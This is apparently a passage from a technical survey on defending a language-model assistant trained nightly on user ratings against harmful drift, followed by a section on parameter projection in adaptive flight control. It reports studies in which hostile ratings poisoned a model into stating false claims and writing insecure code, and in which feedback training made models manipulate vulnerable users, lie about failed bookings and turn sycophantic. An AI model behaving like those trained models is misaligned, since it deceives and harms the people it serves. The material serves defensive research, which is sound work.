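| At each update | CPO | An excess that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| On average | Lagrangian, CPO, Safe RLHF | A few very harmful cases among many harmless ones |
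| With high probability | High-confidence improvement | A wrongly accepted update, at a stated rate |
| In every run | Shield with a running total | Harm up to the budget in each run |
| In every state | Shield that looks ahead | Harm that its rule or its model leaves out |

A method can guarantee safety in every state without a shield. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), a method that planned on a 50 × 50 grid took no unsafe actions in one Safety Gym test, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods took some as they learned.

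### When the cost signal is wrong

All these methods depend on measuring harm correctly. The Lagrange multiplier scales the measured harm, so a harmful reply scored as harmless carries no penalty, however large the multiplier. High-confidence tests and classifier-based shields use the same scores.

Learning makes such errors worse. Suppose the cost model catches 86% of harmful replies and the limit on the measured harm rate is 1%. If the mix of harmful replies stayed the same, the true rate would be at most about 1.2%. But if the missed replies earn high rewards, training will make them more common, and the true rate can rise to any level while the measured rate stays near zero.

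Safe RLHF illustrates how a cost model can be less accurate in new situations. In the first round, the model's safe-or-unsafe judgments were 95.62% accurate on test data. In the second round, researchers added prompts from red-teaming, and the new cost model reached only 84.54%. The test data also changed, so the drop may partly reflect harder examples. The labels were noisy, since annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time.

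Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, point out that errors in estimating future harm can make a policy too cautious or too aggressive. They avoid the estimate by sorting complete runs into good and bad ones, then training the policy to imitate the good runs and avoid the bad ones. In theory this needs only someone who can tell which runs broke the limit, though that person can still make mistakes in recognizing harm.

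When the cost model overestimates harm, the weight on the harm penalty stays high, the assistant refuses more harmless requests, and its ratings stagnate. When the cost model underestimates harm, training appears to go well because measured harm is under the limit, the penalty weight falls to zero, and the reward climbs. Only evidence from outside the cost model, such as user complaints or fresh human labels, reveals the underestimate.

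The developer of the nightly assistant should therefore have people label a sample of replies after each update and compare the labels with the cost model's ratings. A random sample would almost never contain a one-in-a-million harm, so it is better to label the replies whose probability has increased most relative to the reference model, starting with those the cost model rates as safe.

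## Limiting how much any one user can change the model

The limits described so far restrict the total change from a night's ratings, but not how much of that change comes from any one person. Suppose 10,000 users of the nightly assistant each contribute a gradient of length 1. If honest users' gradients point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. A hundred users who all push the same way add $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$ to the average, so one percent of the users can push as hard as everyone else combined. A cap on the distance from the reference model doesn't prevent this, and a persistent group can use up most of the allowed distance.

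### What a few hostile users can do

A user can poison a model through ratings without access to the training system. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the replies. They mixed 200 of this user's ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the result. When choosing between two statements about a made-up animal, the trained model picked the user's false claim up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. It picked false financial news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%. In 60% of its answers to programming requests, it included a security flaw that the user had rewarded. Its score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the poisoning.

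Diluting the hostile ratings did little to weaken their effect. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones push in mostly unrelated directions and don't cancel them.

The effect was much weaker on open questions about the animal or the news, which the model had to answer in its own words. It usually kept to its original answers, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were hostile, only 16% of its replies contained false claims. With a second training method, DPO, the figures were about 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones. The models were small, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial services.

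Other estimates of how much poisoned data an attack needs vary. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a hidden trigger in a model, and another in which attackers succeeded by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that attackers who add false data may need a large amount of it. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the amount needed depends on what the attacker wants to change. Hillel and colleagues needed far more ratings to establish a new "fact" than to make a known coding habit more common.

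### When the users mean no harm

Ratings can also corrupt a model without an attacker. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and 2% of them rewarded replies that encouraged the behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from what they revealed about themselves and to encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were the same as before training.

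Capping each user's influence would help little here. Even if each of the 2% has only one vote, no one else's votes affect how the model treats people like them, so nothing counteracts theirs.

Williams and colleagues also tried filtering the ratings, with mixed results. In one test, a second model removed from the training data any conversations it judged harmful. A booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, but the same kind of harm appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

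OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 and made ChatGPT validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update included a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in behavior tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched it. The company began a full rollback on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

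A cap on individual users would probably not have prevented the sycophancy, since OpenAI's account suggests it came from a preference for agreeable replies that many users share. To guard against a shared preference, the developer needs to limit the model's resulting behavior, for example with a safety specification for sycophancy.

### One vote per verified account

Heavy users can dominate the training data even if they mean no harm. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained on about 240,000 emails from Enron employees. The median sender had written 2 emails and the most prolific had written 5,049. If every email counts equally, the most prolific sender has about 2,500 times the influence of the median sender and 2.1% of the total.

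The simplest defense has three steps:

1. Accept ratings only from accounts tied to something that is hard to duplicate, such as a payment card.
2. Average each account's ratings for the night into one contribution.
3. Give every account the same weight, however many ratings it sent.

Users can also vote directly between versions of the model. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that makes a random change to a model, compares the changed version with an earlier one, and keeps only the result of the comparison. If a majority vote decides, each round passes one bit from the users to the model. After $b$ rounds, users can have chosen among at most $2^b$ models. The algorithm proposed all of them, so hostile users can only influence which proposal wins.

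How much a few hostile votes matter depends on how close the vote is. If 55% of 10,000 users prefer the new version, 50 hostile votes almost never change the result. If users have no preference on average, their votes fall within 50 of a tie about 68% of the time, and whoever controls 50 votes then decides the outcome. Labiad and colleagues bound the chance that $m$ corrupted votes out of $s$ per round change the final model by

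$$b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

For one round in this example, the formula gives 40%, which is too low. When votes are evenly split, the bound must be twice as large. With that correction, keeping the chance below 1% over 100 rounds, with 50 hostile votes in each, would take about 650 billion votes per round. This assumes the worst case, in which every round is close to a tie.

### Clipping each user's gradient

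Most online learning uses gradients, and the equivalent of a capped vote is a cap on the length of each user's gradient. Chua and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ users.
2. For each user $i$, average the gradients from a few of that user's records to get $g_i$.
3. If $g_i$ is longer than the clipping norm $C$, shorten it to length $C$:
$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\; \|g_i\|/C)}.$$
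4. Average the clipped gradients and take a training step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat g_i$.

An account that turns hostile replaces one vector of length at most $C$ with another, and two such vectors are at most $2C$ apart. So $m$ coordinated accounts can move the average by at most $2mC/n$. With 10,000 users and 50 coordinated accounts, that is 1% of the clipping norm. If the accounts push in the same direction for a hundred nights, their total effect can reach the full clipping norm, which is the most that all 10,000 users could contribute in one night. These figures cover only the direct effect. From the second night on, honest users rate replies from an altered model, which may weaken or strengthen the change.

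Clipping limits each user's effect on the averaged gradient, but the optimizer can undo that limit. Optimizers like Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. If only hostile accounts contribute to a weight's gradient, that weight can take a nearly full-sized step however small the gradient. A developer who relies on clipping should therefore use plain gradient descent, or cap the final step as well.

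### Medians and trimmed means

A single extreme value can distort an average. If five users' gradients for one weight are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, their mean is 10.8. The median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 1.03. Robust aggregation computes the median or the trimmed mean for every weight.

If the developer has already clipped the gradients, taking the median adds little protection against a small group of hostile accounts. Suppose honest users' values for each weight follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. Fifty hostile accounts among 10,000 can move the median by about $0.006\sigma$ by putting all their values on one side. Over all the weights, this shift is about 0.6% of the length of a typical honest gradient, similar to what clipping allows.

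Computing a median also requires storing every user's gradient at once, whereas an average needs only a running total. For the adapter with 13.6 million weights in Lee and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 gradients would take about 544 GB.

Chua and colleagues tested a related method that checks whether most users' gradients lie close together. If they do, it drops the outliers and averages the rest. Otherwise it stops without producing a useful update. Its guarantees assume that all records come from the same distribution, which Chua and colleagues conclude may be too restrictive for real data.

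### User-level differential privacy

Differential privacy began as a way to protect the people whose data trains a model, but it also limits poisoning. After clipping, the developer adds random noise to the average, so that no one can tell with confidence whether a particular user took part. Formally, a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies user-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if

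$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in whether they include one user's entire data.

To get a poisoning bound, let $S$ be the event that the updated assistant gives a harmful reply, and let $p$ be its probability without the colluding users. Adding $k$ colluding users one at a time applies the definition $k$ times, which gives

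$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and a harm that would otherwise occur once in a million replies, the limits per million replies are:

| Colluding users | Limit if $\delta = 0$ | Added if $\delta$ is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 22,026 (2.2%) | 12,818 |

With 50 colluding users, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection. Keeping 50 users from more than doubling the harm would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.014. The guarantee also weakens as a user takes part in more updates. In the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ values of the updates add up, so one user who takes part on ten nights counts as much as ten users on one night. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but the total still grows with each update.

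The probability $p$ applies to the model that the same training would have produced without the colluding users. The reference model might cause less harm than that model, because honest users can also make an assistant worse.

Noise also reduces what the model learns. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails, using up to ten per sender. Its perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$. On book summaries, where the guarantee protected each book instead of each writer, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

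### Attackers who adapt while the model learns

An attacker on an online learner can watch each new version and adjust the next ratings. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, developed what they believe is the first general method for certifying a limit on the damage such an attacker can do. In their setup, the learner updates its weights on one data point at a time. With a fixed probability $\alpha$, the attacker chooses that point from an allowed set, knowing everything that has happened so far. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of a loss $\ell(w)$. For any function $\lambda$ of the weights,

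$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{w,\,z}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(w')] - \lambda(w) + \ell(w)\Big),$$

where $w'$ stands for the weights after one update from $w$ in which the attacker may supply the point $z$. The reason is that, in the long run, $\lambda$ neither rises nor falls on average. Adding its change to the loss therefore leaves the average loss the same, and no average can exceed the maximum.

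For example, suppose the assistant learns one number, a running average of ratings with the update $w' = (1-\eta)w + \eta z$. Honest ratings are 0, hostile ratings lie between −1 and 1, and the loss is $w$ itself. If $\lambda(w) = w/\eta$ and a share $\alpha$ of the ratings are hostile, the expected change in $\lambda$ per update is $-w + \alpha z$. Adding the loss leaves $\alpha z$, which is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of the ratings are hostile, the long-run average of $w$ is at most 0.01, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can reach that limit by always sending a 1. Unlike the clipped updates, this update removes a share $\eta$ of the old value at every step, so the effect of hostile ratings can't accumulate indefinitely.

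For real learning problems, Bose and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest limit. They can do this efficiently for estimating averages and for linear classifiers when the defense is regularization or added noise. In image classification tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, the loss under every attack they tried stayed below the certified limit.

They also applied the method to a reward model. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn prompts and replies from a public dataset of human scores into about 30 numbers each, then trained a linear model to predict helpfulness or correctness. They used the certificate to help choose the learning rate and the strength of regularization. Some poor choices left the reward model vulnerable to adaptive attacks, while settings with lower certified limits were more robust.

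The certificate covers the average loss of a linear reward model, not the behavior of a language model trained on that reward. A rare harm would barely change the average. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

The method fits best with best-of-$N$ sampling, where the ratings train only a scorer. That design already caps the number of harmful replies, and a certificate for a linear scorer would also bound how much hostile ratings could worsen the choice of reply.

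### What the caps cost honest users

All these bounds apply to each account separately, and one person can have many accounts. If each account gets one rating a night, the hundred hostile ratings that worked for Hillel and colleagues would take 100 accounts on one night or ten accounts over ten nights. If a verified account cost \$2 to create, 100 accounts would cost \$200, so verification makes an attack more expensive but does not rule it out. A developer can treat accounts that share a payment card or a device as one user, but this also merges the votes of honest people in the same household.

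Robust aggregation can prevent a model from adapting to honest minorities. Suppose 3% of the assistant's users rely on screen readers and want replies without tables. For a weight that affects only those replies, the other 97% of users have a gradient of zero. A plain average moves the weight 3% as far as it would if only this group were averaged. The median is zero every night, and so is a trimmed mean that drops 5% of the values at each end, just as they would be if the 3% were hostile.

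Some disagreements between users have no correct answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed reply that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. Personal settings can accommodate these differences without changing the shared weights, and they confine a hostile user's influence to that user's own account. But Williams and colleagues expect that training a separate model for each user would worsen the targeting of vulnerable users.

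Developers therefore need to separate personal requests from corrections that apply to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to sort feedback from real conversations this way. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as applying to all users who might ask the same question. The rest included requests such as making a recipe vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these classifications.

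The same study shows that a developer who discards feedback loses useful corrections. When two models revised flawed replies from real conversations, the larger one fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. The smaller one fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. In cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A judge used to screen out suspicious ratings could therefore reject corrections that the model would not make on its own. These figures are approximate, because the automatic check for whether a reply had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations.

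Caps also slow urgent corrections. If 50 honest users report the same dangerous answer, clipping limits them to the same 1% a night as 50 attackers. Such reports should go to staff who can act at once. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) the night before it began the full rollback.

### What to log

A cap limits how much damage a hostile user can do before anyone notices. To find and remove that damage afterwards, the developer needs records made at the time of each update:

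- each rating, with the request, the reply, a pseudonymous account number and the version of the model that wrote the reply;
- the accounts and records in each night's batch, with the random seed, clipping norm and learning rate;
- the weights and the optimizer's internal state before each update;
- each account's creation date, its form of verification and any links to other accounts.

The developer can then recompute any user's clipped gradient when needed, instead of storing 544 GB a night. If the assistant starts giving a harmful reply $y$ to a request $x$, the contribution of user $i$ is approximately

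$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_t \hat g_{i,t} \cdot \nabla_w \log \pi_{w_t}(y \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over the nights $t$ on which that user took part. This estimates how much the user's ratings raised the log-probability of the reply. It assumes small, plain gradient steps. A group of accounts with high scores and nearly parallel gradients may be working together, but honest users with the same complaint would look similar, so someone has to read the ratings.

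To remove a source, as with a single night's adapter change, the developer has to return to the version before its first contribution and repeat the later updates without it. If an account first contributed on night 40 and the developer discovers it after the update on night 100, the developer has to repeat 61 updates. Some influence can remain even then, because from night 41 on, honest users were rating replies from a model that the hostile account had already changed. Discarding those ratings would lose two months of honest feedback, but keeping them could bring back part of the change. The developer can repeat the updates both ways and test each result for the harmful reply.

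These records also show who asked the assistant what, so they need strict access controls and a deletion date. After that date, the developer can no longer trace an influence to its source.

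## Parameter projection and stability in adaptive control

In adaptive control, engineers can sometimes prove properties of a system's behavior when they limit the controller's parameters. They use adaptive control for machines whose properties they can't know exactly in advance. For example, how strongly an autopilot should react to a gust depends on speed, altitude and damage, so an adaptive autopilot changes its own parameters in flight. The proofs are possible because engineers can write equations for the system under control, called the plant.

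### Model-reference adaptive control

The most common design starts from a target model, an equation for how the plant should move. (Engineers call it a reference model, but it is not an earlier, assessed version of the controller.) The controller compares the plant's motion with the target model's and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference. Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2012), in *Adaptive Systems with Closed–loop Reference Models*, give the standard equations. A dot marks a rate of change over time:

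$$\dot x = A_p x + b u, \qquad u = \theta^\top x + r, \qquad \dot\theta = -\Gamma\, x\, e^\top P\, b.$$

Here $x$ is the plant's measured state, $u$ the control signal, $r$ the pilot's command and $\theta$ the adjustable parameters. The plant matrix $A_p$ is unknown, and $b$ is known. The error $e$ is the difference between the plant's state and the target model's, $\Gamma$ sets the adaptation rate, and $P$ is a fixed matrix computed from the target model.

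The design assumes that some ideal value $\theta^*$ would make the plant behave exactly like the target model, but it does not require knowing $\theta^*$.

### A proof for a plant with one state

Suppose a plant has a single state $x$ that the controller should hold at zero:

$$\dot x = a x + u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \dot k = g x^2.$$

If $a$ is positive, any deviation grows by itself. The controller pushes back with strength $k$, called the gain. Any fixed gain above $a$ would work, but the controller doesn't know $a$, so it raises $k$ as long as there is a deviation, with adaptation rate $g$.

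The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is never negative and, like energy in a system with friction, never increases. Choose any gain $k^*$ above $a$ and let

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2g}.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = x\dot x + \frac{(k-k^*)\,\dot k}{g} = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = -(k^*-a)\,x^2.$$

The changing gain $k$ cancels out. Since $V$ never increases, $x$ and $k$ stay bounded. $V$ also can't fall below zero, so $x$ must go to zero.

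The same calculation with $k^* = a$ gives $\dot V = 0$, so $x^2 + (k-a)^2/g$ stays constant. With $a = g = 1$ and initial values $x = 1$ and $k = 0$, the deviation grows to 1.41 and then vanishes, while the gain ends at 2.41. The gain stops rising because the deviation has vanished, not because it has converged to a correct value.

### How a small disturbance causes drift

Now add a constant disturbance $d$, such as a steady wind:

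$$\dot x = (a-k)x + d.$$

The gain can never decrease, so it either settles or grows forever. If it settled, the wind would keep $x$ away from zero, and then $\dot k = gx^2$ would keep raising the gain. It therefore grows forever. Once $k$ is well above $a$, the deviation is about $d/(k-a)$, and solving for the gain gives

$$k \approx a + (3 g d^2 t)^{1/3}.$$

This is parameter drift. With $a = g = d = 1$ and a start at $x = 0$ and $k = 2$, the figures are:

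| Time | Gain $k$ | Deviation $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6.7 | 0.18 |
| 1 hour | 23.1 | 0.045 |
| 4 hours | 36.1 | 0.028 |

The deviation keeps shrinking, so the controller appears to be improving. But the model leaves out the actuators, the motors that carry out its commands, and real ones take time to respond. Suppose the command passes through two lags of 0.05 seconds, one after the other. For a fixed gain and $a = 1$, the loop's motion is a sum of terms $e^{st}$, where $s$ solves

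$$(s-1)(0.05s+1)^2 + k \;=\; 0.0025s^3 + 0.0975s^2 + 0.9s + (k-1) \;=\; 0.$$

The loop is stable if every solution has a negative real part. For this cubic, the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the coefficients, requires $k - 1 > 0$ and

$$0.0975 \times 0.9 > 0.0025\,(k-1),$$

so the gain must lie between 1 and 36.1. After about four hours, the drifting gain passes the upper limit. The plant then oscillates about three times a second, with growing swings that raise the gain faster.

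### The projection operator

Projection in adaptive control prevents drift by changing the update rule at the edge of an allowed range. For one parameter with a maximum of $k_{\max}$, the rule becomes

$$\dot k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = k_{\max},\\ g x^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With several parameters, the operator removes the part of the update that points out of the allowed set and keeps the part along its edge. Gibson and colleagues use a smooth version, which weakens outward updates gradually across a thin layer.

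Projection doesn't spoil the Lyapunov argument, provided the ideal value $\theta^*$ is in the allowed set. If $y$ is the original update and $\text{Proj}(y)$ the projected one, then

$$(\theta - \theta^*)^\top\big(\text{Proj}(y) - y\big) \le 0.$$

The operator removes only outward motion, and $\theta^*$ lies inward, so the removal can only lower $\dot V$.

For the plant with two lags, restricting the gain to between 2 and 20 keeps it inside the stable limits of 1 and 36. Under the same wind, the gain reaches 20 after about 38 minutes and stops there, and the deviation settles at 0.053.

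A cap of 0.8 also keeps the parameter bounded, but it does not stabilize the plant. Even without the lags, the deviation grows at a rate of at least $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ per second, which multiplies it by about 160,000 in a minute. Projection guarantees only that the parameter stays in the range. To show that the range is safe, the designer needs the equations for the plant and the lags.

### When the gain changes over time

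The test above covers each gain as if it never changed. A loop that is stable at every fixed gain can still become unstable when the gain keeps moving, much as a child on a swing builds up height by shifting weight at the right moments. A designer can rule this out in two ways:

- Limit how fast the gain changes. If it moves slowly enough, the loop behaves at each moment almost like one with a fixed gain.
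- Find one Lyapunov function that decreases for every gain in the range, however fast the gain moves.

For the plant with two lags, the circle criterion, a standard stability test for changing gains, shows that a quadratic function of the second kind exists for gains from 2 to about 13 but not for the whole range from 2 to 20. The wider range is still safe with the rule $\dot k = gx^2$ because the gain can only rise, so it must settle at 20 or below, and the fixed-gain analysis then applies. In most adaptive controllers the parameters can both rise and fall, so these controllers need one of the two conditions.

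Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, call robustness to unmodeled dynamics, such as lags, a long-standing problem. They solve it for linear plants whose whole state can be measured. Their smooth projection lets them use the properties of a linear system while the parameter lies on the edge of its range, which removes a restriction on the plant's starting state.

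### What the general proof assumes

The proof for model-reference adaptive control with projection needs several facts about the plant:

- Its equations have a known form, and some ideal parameter value matches the target model.
- The designer knows a bound on the ideal parameters, so that the allowed set contains them.
- Disturbances are bounded, including any effect that the equations leave out.
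- The controller can measure the state and knows which way a control signal pushes it.

If the only unknowns are the plant's parameters, Gibson and colleagues prove that the error enters a region of known size. For the one-state target model $\dot x_m = -x_m + r$, the region is

$$|e| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\gamma}}\;(2\vartheta + \varepsilon),$$

where $\gamma$ is the adaptation rate, $\vartheta$ the bound on the ideal parameter and $\varepsilon$ the thickness of the projection layer. With $\vartheta = 10$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 100$, the error is eventually at most 3.0. Raising $\gamma$ to 10,000 lowers this to 0.3. A bounded disturbance enlarges the region but leaves it finite. Fast adaptation has a cost, however, because it can make the control signal change quickly, and Gibson and colleagues note that this directly affects robustness to unmodeled dynamics and to limits on actuator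 speed.

### Leakage as an alternative

Instead of setting a hard limit, engineers can add a term that pulls the parameter back. Sigma-modification uses a constant pull:

$$\dot k = g\,(x^2 - \sigma k).$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ and the same wind, the gain settles at about 10.7. But if the wind stops, the pull lowers the gain to 1, the edge of stability, and the deviation settles at 0.03 instead of zero. Pulling the gain toward a known stable value, such as 2, avoids this. The term then acts like the quadratic penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference version.

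A wind ten times as strong would outweigh sigma-modification in the same way, and the gain would rise toward 47, past the stable limit of 36.

E-modification scales the pull by the size of the error:

$$\dot k = g\,(x^2 - \sigma |x| k).$$

The pull disappears when the error does, so a controller that is performing well keeps what it has learned. This rule doesn't set a hard limit either. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Experimental Validation* (Protoulis and Alexandridis, 2026) combines constant leakage with projection in a controller and tests it on a quadcopter.

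### The X-15 accident and Rohrs's counterexamples

On November 15, 1967, the third X-15 rocket plane, the only one with an adaptive controller, entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5 (Orr, Barshi and Statler, *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, 2015). The pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, the adaptive controller made it oscillate, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart (The Aviationist, *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5*, 2017).

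Besides the controller, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) point to interactions between the aircraft's systems and oversights in the design of the pilot's displays and controls as causes of the accident. The accident board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of pilots for sensitivity to vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Both measures address pilot disorientation rather than the learning system. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the anomalous behavior in simulation with a detailed model of the original controller, and used later theory to design a replacement with a stability proof.

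By the early 1980s, researchers had stability proofs for many adaptive controllers, but the proofs assumed that the plant's equations were complete. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied plants with unmeasurable disturbances and fast dynamics that the equations omit. They found two operators with infinite gain in the error equations, so a finite input can produce an unlimited response. Some ordinary-looking commands or disturbances could therefore push the parameters up until the omitted dynamics became unstable, as in the plant with two lags.

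When a journal published Rohrs and colleagues' counterexamples in 1985, the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström because the work had provoked years of discussion. Remedies such as leakage and projection address the instability that the counterexamples exposed. A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists various modifications that researchers developed to counteract such instabilities.

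### Limits on learning in NASA's F-15

NASA's F-15 Intelligent Flight Control System put a neural network that learned in flight into a modified fighter. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe how it worked. A conventional controller flew the aircraft, and the network added corrections when the response differed from the target model, for instance after a control surface jammed. The network's weights $W$ followed a form of e-modification:

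$$\dot W = -G\,\big(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W\big),$$

where $Z$ is a learning signal computed from the error, $B_a$ holds functions of the sensor readings and commands, $G$ is the adaptation rate and $L$ sets the strength of the leakage. A Lyapunov proof guaranteed that the error and the weights would stay bounded, and configuration files also set upper and lower limits on the weights.

Even so, in one simulator test, four weights for the yaw axis (the aircraft's side-to-side turning) grew throughout the run. They stayed well below 1 and had only minor effects when the network was switched off.

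The engineers' main worry was a failure that the proof did not cover. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, and a fault there could send a "hardover", a command that moves a control surface quickly and holds it there. They therefore limited what the network could do in several other ways:

1. The network could run only within set ranges of speed, altitude, rotation and acceleration. Outside them, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller.
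2. A "floating limiter" kept each of the network's commands inside a moving window. The window followed the command slowly, so brief, fast corrections passed freely, but a command that kept pushing in one direction hit the edge.
3. At the edge, the limiter slowed the command and told the network to stop learning. If the command stayed there for 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the aircraft returned to the conventional controller.
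4. Before flight, engineers inserted a simulated hardover every half second through each test maneuver. They did not fly a maneuver if any fault took the structure above 80% of its design load, unless further analysis showed that the simulated stick inputs were partly responsible.

The ranges alone were not enough. In one simulated hardover they disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In another, sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not react at all. The floating limiter made a large difference in simulation:

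| Simulated fault before the hardover | Peak without floating limiter | Peak with it |
|---|---|---|
| Canard (small forward wing) moving the wrong way | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| Left stabilator (movable tail surface) locked | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

In the canard case, some loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well under 80% with it. The limiter works on the network's output, so it doesn't need any information about the weights. It was sometimes too strict, and with the largest faults it could disconnect the network within a few time steps, at least when the stick inputs came from a script rather than a recording of a pilot.

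Larson and colleagues compare simulation with a flight in which the left stabilator locked at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The aircraft's response matched the simulation closely, apart from a very small yaw signal from the network. This supports using the simulator to choose the limits. The comparison doesn't measure how much the network helped the pilot, and the hardover figures come from simulation, not flight.

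### Formal verification of adaptive controllers

A flight test covers one fault at a time, while a proof can cover a whole class of faults. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, used software to search for such proofs for a controller of the kind in the F-15. He chose the general form of a Lyapunov function, left some numbers open, and had a program look for values that make the function decrease in every relevant state. The results depended on the assumptions:

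- If the squared difference between the network's correction and the true effect of the damage stays below 1, the squared tracking error always returns to 1 or less. This holds for any initial weights and any type of damage.
- Without that assumption, the squared tracking error eventually approaches 5% of the squared difference or less. The program could not prove a stronger version in which the error gets there in finite time.
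- The weights stay bounded if the damage and the network's input functions are both constant. Tiwari calls the condition on the input functions a strong assumption, since in flight they vary with the aircraft's motion.

Automated tools could handle only small designs, and even models with five variables were sometimes too large. The analysis also found a weakness in another learning method, which estimates the damaged aircraft's properties from sensor data. If the readings vary in too few directions, the estimate barely improves. With random fluctuations of 0.1%, the estimate was still 10% wrong after 10,000 readings. The controller Tiwari studied produced almost exactly this kind of data.

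Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, explain that good control can cause the same problem. When a controller performs well, its commands hardly change, so most of the remaining variation in the data is sensor noise, and a learner that keeps updating fits that noise. Engineers can stop the learning at such times or deliberately vary the commands, but both fixes are hard to verify. Jacklin and colleagues also point out that gain scheduling, a simpler method, is sometimes better. The designer computes and tests gains for different conditions in advance, and the controller only switches or interpolates between them.

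Later work treats whatever the network fails to learn as a disturbance. In *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021) use this to derive an explicit bound on the distance from the target path. In the long run the bound is proportional to the learning error, so a designer still needs a limit on that error. Protoulis and Alexandridis assume such a limit only inside a bounded set of states. They warn that outside this set the network has to extrapolate and control may fail, so their controller includes a barrier that keeps the state inside.

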